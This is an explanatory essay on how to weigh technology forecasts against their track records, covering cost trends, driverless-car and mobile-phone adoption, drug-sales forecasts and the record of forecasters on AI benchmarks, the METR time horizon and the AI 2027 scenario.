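A design's complexity may help forecast costs even for technologies that have no cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much it must be adapted to each site. Researchers then convert the ratings into a learning rate, based on technologies with known rates. In tests on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Experts seem to be better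 at judging a design than at guessing its price, although three energy technologies are a small test.

The successful forecasts were also based on long records. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for more than 30 years when Farmer and Lafond made their forecast, whereas nuclear power had no downward cost trend to extrapolate.

Continued investment matters too, because companies learn to cut costs by building more units. It is hard to prove that higher production lowers costs, since people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered equipment because they needed it rather than because it had become cheap. Higher demand did lower costs, but a simple time trend predicted them about as well as Wright's law did. Investment can also stop suddenly. In 2025 the IEA's *Renewable electricity* cut its forecast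 of American renewable growth by almost half, largely because of changes in tax credits and permits.

Clock speed met all of these conditions, with tiny repeated parts, a long trend and heavy investment, but it still stalled when it reached a physical limit. So before trusting a trend, it helps to ask what would stop it and whether some part of the total isn't improving at all.

### A fast trend with a short record

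Suppose the price of having an AI system do a fixed set of office tasks has halved every year for five years, and a forecaster expects it to fall to 1/32 of today's level in another five. The tasks have to stay the same, or changes in quality get mixed up with changes in price, a problem Farmer and Lafond had with television sets.

In their data, technologies that improved faster also had more scatter, and the fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.55 for a price that halves every year. With five past changes and good and bad years that come in runs, the one-standard-deviation error is a factor of about nine, or a little over three years at this rate of decline. So the price might reach the forecast level anywhere between about two and eight years from now, and roughly one time in three the date would fall outside that range. This assumes that AI prices behave like those of the 53 technologies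 and that nothing stops the trend. With only three past changes there is no usable estimate, because the correction for estimating *K* divides by *m* − 3, which is zero.

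## Check an adoption forecast against past sales and use

You can't tell from a trend in cost or performance when large numbers of people will use a technology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attended a talk in 1987 that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's self-driving taxis. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that in August 2026 Waymo led the American market and had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. That is still a tiny share of the city's cars, 39 years after the talk.

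### What car companies promised

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 list of 20 dated predictions about driverless cars by major executives. Eighteen had target dates of 2025 or earlier, some as early as 2018. None of those 18 had come true by January 2026. For a prediction made in 2017 with a target date of 2020, the duration ratio had by then reached 3 and was still rising.

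These 18 misses are weaker evidence than 18 unrelated ones would be, because the companies were all waiting for solutions to much the same problems. Brooks also grades strictly and doesn't count a car as driverless if it relies on remote human help. A more lenient grader might say that some of the promises have since come true.

| Date | Driverless taxis in American cities |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Cruise, a General Motors company, ran a regular service in San Francisco until GM suspended it late in the year |
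| End of 2024 | Waymo operated in three cities, and GM had closed Cruise |
| End of 2025 | Waymo operated in five cities, and Amazon's Zoox in small parts of two |
| Mid-2026 | Waymo was expanding towards ten cities, and Zoox was still small |

Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still expected the company to reach ten cities by the end of the year.

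Companies differed in how well they kept their short-range promises. Waymo said it would add two cities in 2025 and did. In October of that year, Tesla's chief executive said its Austin service would grow to 500 cars by December, then a month later spoke of doubling the fleet, which meant about 60. Tesla also planned to enter six more cities by the end of the year, but by then it was operating in none of them. A promise to extend a service that already works is easier to keep than a promise to create one, so it makes sense to check a company's recent record before judging its forecast by the whole industry's record.

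### What slows down a technology that works

A driverless car can handle ordinary streets long before it can handle everything that happens on them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. They sent so many requests at once that replies came late, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

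This is hard to staff for. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs help once an hour and a reply takes one minute, about 17 people are busy at any time. If a power cut means each car needs help every five minutes, the company suddenly needs 200. Remote staff also use up some of the money saved on drivers, so Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these services make a profit.

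Governments can hold a technology back or speed it up. Brooks thinks Tesla stayed out of the six cities because it couldn't get permits. In Norway, battery-electric cars made up 89 percent of new car sales in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars. In the United States, they made up less than 8.5 percent in 2025. A forecast based only on the quality of electric cars would have been badly wrong about at least one of these countries.

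Companies then have to build the machines. Waymo had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and was building 2,000 more with a parts supplier in Arizona. Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as an example of exceptionally fast growth in a complex technology. Its total number of launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 37 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet would take more than 14 years to grow a hundredfold.

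Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though it needs no factory, and he thinks that reshaping the whole economy takes more than 50. The free operating system Linux dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Some firms wait to see how new software works for others, and some don't want to change how they work. An AI system that could do a junior engineer's job would meet the same reluctance, and employers would also have to decide who deals with its rare mistakes.

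When a reader objected that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe this time is different. He may be right, but he chose the examples himself, and they don't include the fastest cases, such as mobile phones. Americans had 3.5 million of them at the end of 1989 and 128 million twelve years later.

### A sceptic's scorecard

Brooks published his own dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He meant them to counter the excitement of the time, and many readers thought them very pessimistic. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year.

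| Event | Brooks's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Five cities at the end of 2025 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city has come close |
| A driverless taxi goes anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something similar by the end of 2024, with remote human help |

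Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall. His scorecard hardly shows this, because a "not before" forecast can fail only if the event comes too soon. For example, he counts his electric-car forecast as correct but calls it "probably wildly optimistic", because sales would have to more than triple to reach 30 percent. His record is therefore a fair test of whether a sceptic's dates are too late, but it provides little evidence about whether they are too early.

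The date in the table's last forecast may well have been too late. Brooks said such a taxi service would take at least 14 years, and a service resembling it arrived within seven, a duration ratio of 0.5 or less. He marks the forecast as neither right nor wrong, because everyone in 2018 was talking about cars that needed no human help. A passenger who wants a ride with nobody at the wheel might well mark it wrong. Anyone forecasting that AI will take over a job needs to decide in advance whether a system that people help behind the scenes counts.

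### Mobile phones and the S-shaped curve

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of communications, agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic. But he lists mobile phones, computers, cars and railways as exceptions. They all spread further than people expected, sometimes including their inventors or promoters.

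Time's *Shocker* reproduces a 1980 projection by the phone maker Motorola that ten large American markets would have 207,399 wireless phones in 2000. The projection was far too low on any reading, though nobody can calculate the precise error because it isn't clear exactly what the total counts. According to the article that carried the projection, most of the phones would be in cars, and pocket phones might matter one day if they could work indoors.

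A more famous story is that the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, and that AT&T left the market as a result. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* repeats it, citing McKinsey's website instead of the original report, and calls the devices smartphones, which didn't exist then. The story may be true, but Motorola's projection is better documented and illustrates the same point.

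One reason these errors are so large is that early sales say little about where sales will stop. Odlyzko notes that the spread of a new technology tends to follow a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. On this curve, the quantity

share of people using it ÷ (final share − share of people using it)

grows by the same factor every year. The next table starts with 1 percent of people using a product and doubles this quantity every year, first for a product that everyone will eventually use and then for one that will stop at 10 percent.

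| Years from now | Share if everyone adopts it in the end | Share if it stops at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 24% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 72% | 9.7% |

The two products would look the same in an ordinary survey after one year, but after eight years one has more than seven times as many users as the other. Forecasters who thought of mobile phones as equipment for cars in effect chose the right-hand column. Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect too much growth. The electric car share of American sales rose from 5.3 percent in early 2022 to 8.1 percent at the end of 2023, but was only 7.4 percent in the second quarter of 2025.

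Odlyzko also warns against assuming that a new technology will replace the old one. People expected railways to do away with horses, but passengers and goods still needed horses to get to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. A forecaster could have been right about the spread of railways and still been wrong about horses by decades. Similarly, a forecast that most companies will use AI for programming is separate from a forecast that they will employ fewer programmers.

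### The hype cycle and market research firms

The research firm Gartner has published its "hype cycle" chart since 1995. The chart is a curve that shows expectations for a new technology rising to a peak, collapsing and then partly recovering. Gartner places technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach mainstream use. It tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time".

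Independent checks of Gartner's hype cycle are few and mostly unfavourable. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany searched for a review of past hype cycles, found nothing useful and wrote one himself, as he explains in Predictive Analytics World. His firm, Icon Ventures, says 20 years of predictions held up "not that well". According to a summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany found that many listed technologies died and some problems took much longer to solve than anyone expected, while major technologies went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

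Analytics India Magazine's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Emerging Technologies 2016* is more favorable, calling Gartner's timing remarkably accurate and citing tablet computers as an example. But the same article reports that Gartner put driverless cars five to ten years from mainstream use in 2015 and more than ten years away in 2016. That moved the earliest possible date from 2020 to after 2026. The added caution was justified, and anyone who had relied on the 2015 forecast would have been too early.

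None of these reviews scored the sales forecasts that market research firms sell. Wood Mackenzie's forecast that solar installations would level off was too low, but one miss doesn't establish a bias. Before correcting such a forecast, you would need to get the firm's old ones and compare them with what happened. If the firm won't supply them, you have no good reason to move its figure up or down, though you do have reason to treat it as very uncertain.

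### Forecasts of drug sales

Forecasts and outcomes are much better documented for drug sales, because analysts publish forecasts for each new drug and companies later report their sales. Myoung Cha, Bassel Rifai and Pasha Sarraf of McKinsey compared more than 1,700 forecasts for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011 with the drugs' actual peak sales. In their 2013 study, the overall median forecast was within 4 percent of the actual figure, according to Business Insider, but more than 60 percent of the forecasts were over 40 percent too high or too low.

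Forecasts improved slowly once a drug was on sale. Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts* reports that forecasts missed peak sales by 71 percent a year before launch, 58 percent at launch and 45 percent six years later. They were no more accurate for drugs that followed a similar product than for the first of their kind. Before launch, analysts tended to underestimate sales of large companies' drugs and overestimate sales of small companies' drugs, which partly explains how such large errors could nearly cancel out.

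First-year sales fell short of forecasts more often. McKinsey's *The secret of successful drug launches* (2014) found that two-thirds of 210 drugs sold less in their first year than analysts had expected a year before launch. Deloitte's later *Successful drug launch strategy* found that 36 percent of drugs missed first-year expectations and 26 percent far exceeded them. Analysts may be better at judging how much a drug will eventually sell than how quickly doctors will start to prescribe it.

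Drug companies' own forecasts lean further towards optimism. Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies*, checked what companies told Austria's public insurers about 102 new drugs. Over the first three years, the median forecast was 33 percent too high, and forecasts made in 2014 were no better than those made in 2005. For the more innovative drugs the median was 84 percent too high, compared with 4 percent for drugs similar to existing ones. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round.)

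Kossmeier and colleagues suggest that sales may reach the forecast level later than companies expect. Their own figures give this little support, because the median error grew from 18 percent in the first year to 34 percent in the third. A Welsh study they cite found the same pattern. Spending on 49 drugs was 41 percent below forecast in the first year and 62 percent below in the third, and some of these drugs may never have reached the forecast level.

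A company that forecasts sales of its own AI product has a similar interest in a high figure, so its forecast is more likely to be too high than too low. Austria's 33 percent would be a poor correction, because software sells differently from medicine and the Austrian errors varied so much. A range from half to double the forecast would have contained actual sales for only 44 percent of the Austrian drugs.

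## Weigh the record of independent forecasters on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is one of the few cases in which a large group of people made numerical forecasts of AI progress and somebody later checked them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and recruited 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

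By mid-2025, researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and could score those forecasts. The table below uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
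| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same superforecasters expected too much of green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

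A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain the superforecasters' low AI forecasts. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. Unlike the older studies of technology forecasts, the tournament could compare specialists with other skilled forecasters on the same questions, and its results give no general reason to prefer a specialist's date.

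Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extrapolating the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, though assuming no change would have worked badly for the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

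The AI forecasts may have been low partly because both groups expected laboratories to spend little, and someone who expects that will also tend to expect slow progress. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence objected in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. One reader of that article noted from the tournament's report that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, so talking to other forecasters probably didn't help in this case.

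### Earlier contests and surveys

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on these benchmarks once. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected the MATH score to rise from about 7 percent to 13 percent and thought anything above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50 percent. They expected the MMLU score to rise from 44 to 57 percent, and it reached 68. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs.

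Both benchmarks were new, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extrapolate. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had also reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who relied on this specialist assessment would have badly underestimated progress.

Steinhardt did much better the next year. In mid-2022 he forecast the July 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. Both were well within the range he expected, though two results can't prove that he was well calibrated.

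Surveys of AI researchers go back further and cover more than benchmarks. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than they expected in game-playing and robotics and faster in language and programming. The slow progress in robotics fits the older record, in which physical technologies often came later than predicted, but that pattern doesn't explain the slow progress in game-playing, which is software.

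When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, the researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, or answering factual questions better than an expert who could look up the answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. Like the tournament's forecasts, these forecasts were made just before language models improved sharply, so they may be an unusually bad sample of researchers' judgement.

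Nobody can yet score the surveys' best-known forecast, the date when machines will outperform people at every task. But its median moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The median date for full automation of labour, which depends on deployment as well as capability, moved from 2164 to 2116.

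A revision like this shows how much the forecast depends on recent news, but it doesn't measure the error in the earlier forecast, because the later one may be wrong too. Wording matters about as much, since asking about the same event in different ways can shift the median by 10 to 15 years. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date, because Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had also moved towards earlier dates. However, these methods aren't fully independent, since the people behind them were all watching the same AI systems improve.

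### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, an online publication, asked people to forecast where AI would stand a year later, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research group, helped compare their answers with the outcomes. Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
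| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the level set by human experts. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks and the newest models hadn't been tested. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that judgment on an outcome of 66.3 percent. Against the corrected figure, the forecast was almost 13 points too low.

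The forecasts had their largest error on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their answers said only that the test was hard and didn't extend the trend in its scores. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, since doing well on a hacking test might attract unwelcome attention. If scores rose steadily through the year, they passed the forecast level after about seven months (27/47 of the year), a duration ratio of 0.6.

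Only the SWE-bench forecast was clearly too high. Respondents argued that laboratories work hard on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and couldn't say why they had failed. But the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87 percent of the problems, so the median forecast of 88 percent required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

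Forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on revenue from August 2024, but the actual figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion, it passed $16 billion about five months early.

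By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4 percent, but only about 0.6 percent did. They also gave probabilities of 60, 65 and 30 percent that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, respectively. OpenAI raised all three. The forecast for weapons of mass destruction was low partly because many respondents doubted that AI would give beginners meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons.

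These people weren't typical forecasters. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated two benchmarks and the revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a more senior group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI systems have already met or nearly met several of them.

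| Measure | Survey date | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 87% by June 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the first of these, a set of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a given level on it five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so a little luck could change the score a great deal. But a model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5 percent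 of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole surprise.

The FrontierMath forecast looked about five years ahead, and AI passed it within about a year, so the duration ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) is about 0.2 at most. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast for 2030 of 90 percent or more, a level Fable 5 had already nearly reached.

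The third measure, the 80 percent time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then has an AI attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. The 80 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI an 80 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

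When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had come in 18 days.

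That figure is a minimum for the year, because the question asks for the longest horizon any model achieves by year-end. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that a leading model had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes in December 2025. METR expanded its set of tasks between that measurement and the one in May, which may account for some of the sevenfold increase.

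The panel also forecast when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. AI models may already have reached that level. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general index of AI ability into a time horizon. For OpenAI's models, it gives an 80 percent horizon of almost nine hours. But this figure is an extrapolation, and METR's tasks are too short to check it well.

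Naam mainly argues that such horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using the companies' own data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the job, and an expert who knows it well can be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than a test with a clear right answer. The panel's benchmark forecasts were too low, but its members didn't necessarily underestimate how much work AI would take over.

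### One proof and a 20 percent forecast

In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer code to 76,000.

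A 60 percent chance by 2040 implies a much lower chance by 2030. If the chance were the same every year for 15 years, it would be about 6 percent a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)), or 26 percent over five years. Someone who expected AI to keep improving would put more of the chance in the later years, and might have given a solution by 2030 a 20 percent chance.

The proof doesn't refute that forecast, because about one in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance should happen, and this may be one of them. A 20 percent chance is also high enough to prepare for, so a planner who dismissed the possibility can't blame the forecaster.

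The proof is still evidence about who was right. Suppose you initially trusted two forecasters equally, and the first gave the proof a 20 percent chance while the second gave it 80 percent. The proof was four times as likely on the second view, so your odds should now be four to one in favour of the second forecaster. If the first had said 1 percent, the odds would be 80 to one.

The panel's experts disagreed almost this widely. A quarter gave more than an 81 percent chance of a solution by 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30 percent. If the chance is the same every year, those figures imply first-year chances of about 10.5 percent and 2.4 percent. A proof in that first year therefore favours the more confident group by more than four to one. That is a good reason to give their forecasts more weight on similar questions in mathematics, but a much weaker reason to prefer their views on robots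 or employment.

You need several surprises to show that a forecaster's probabilities are generally too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of these, about one in 32,000. Using the experts' probabilities, it would be about one in 500.

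But the outcomes weren't independent, because a better language model tends to do better on all of these tests. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the most generous figures are 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. The superforecasters' record looks bad even at 2.3 percent. The experts' record could plausibly be bad luck, since an 8.6 percent chance comes up about one time in twelve.

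### Year, horizon and familiarity with the trend

The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were much worse than those for 2025. The early forecasters were dealing with new benchmarks, and they worked before ChatGPT, when few people had seen how much a language model could improve in a year. By the end of 2024, forecasters could look back on several years of rapid gains.

The forecasts also covered different lengths of time, almost three years for the tournament's AI questions but only one for the AI Digest's survey. This difference can matter a lot. On FrontierMath, the one-year forecast for the end of 2025 was off by less than a point, but the panel's forecast for 2030 was already too low by June 2026. A short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The forecasts in Steinhardt's contest and the panel's forecast of 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro were inaccurate even though they covered only about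 a year.

Familiarity with the trend probably helped the AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI closely and saw each benchmark's current score before answering. It's less clear that a technical background helps. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, so a lack of computer scientists doesn't explain why the panel's forecasts were low.

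Knowing a trend well helps a forecaster only while the trend continues. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, forecast how long METR's 50 percent horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, by then working at METR, already considered her forecast much too low.

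She may have been reacting partly to noise. The plausible range for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because it had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) argued that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), again warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

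Stronger evidence that progress had sped up came from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company and estimated that its models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this surprised METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt, another well-informed forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, so the top of his range only matches the bottom of METR's.

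The time-horizon trend is also hard to extrapolate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the period when models were crossing the easy stretch would tend to give dates that are too early. In early 2026, however, horizons kept growing quickly beyond that stretch, so this effect was too weak to cancel out whatever was speeding progress up.

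Since 2021, independent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, so their dates for reaching a given score have been too late. The same correction may not apply to their dates for general AI. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that beats 90 percent of professionals at almost all their non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. If that agreement happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

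The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, as does the experts' 75 percent chance that it arrives by 2065. They also gave a 20 percent chance that it won't arrive before 2100. With that included, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not moves to roughly 2057. Anyone comparing this forecast with another should check whether the other makes the same assumption.

The benchmark record is weak evidence about such dates. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people with early AI timelines were about as accurate as people with late ones.

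One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. One important difference between them is how much they think you can infer from a high benchmark score about a machine's ability to do a whole job. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts could have predicted every score in 2025 correctly and still had no reason to change when they expect general AI to arrive.

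## Weigh the record of AI companies and scenario writers

Lifland helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It follows a fictional company that fully automates its coding around the start of 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland's forecasts are easier to check than most because the group attached dates and figures to much of the story so that people could grade it later.

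Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, had done something similar in 2021 with a scenario running to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the result as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Scott Alexander wrote that post and also helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge.

### The pace of AI 2027

The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. Pace is roughly the inverse of the duration ratio, so this corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5. Most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

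| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |

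The forecast that a model would score 85 percent on the benchmark in about three months was clearly wrong. The best model still hadn't reached that score at the end of the year, so the duration ratio was at least 3.

AI 2027's forecast for METR's 80 percent time horizon is harder to grade because the forecasters published a graph with an error in it. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model implied for a scenario like AI 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph.

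The overall figure also depends on how you average. Across all 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power, the mean pace was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. The group preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent.

Suppose, for example, that seven computing predictions are exactly on pace and eight others, two in each of four categories, run at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73 percent. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60 percent. The group chose the second method because it is less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much companies will have. Choosing a method before seeing the results is safest, but this choice at least made the group's own scenario look worse.

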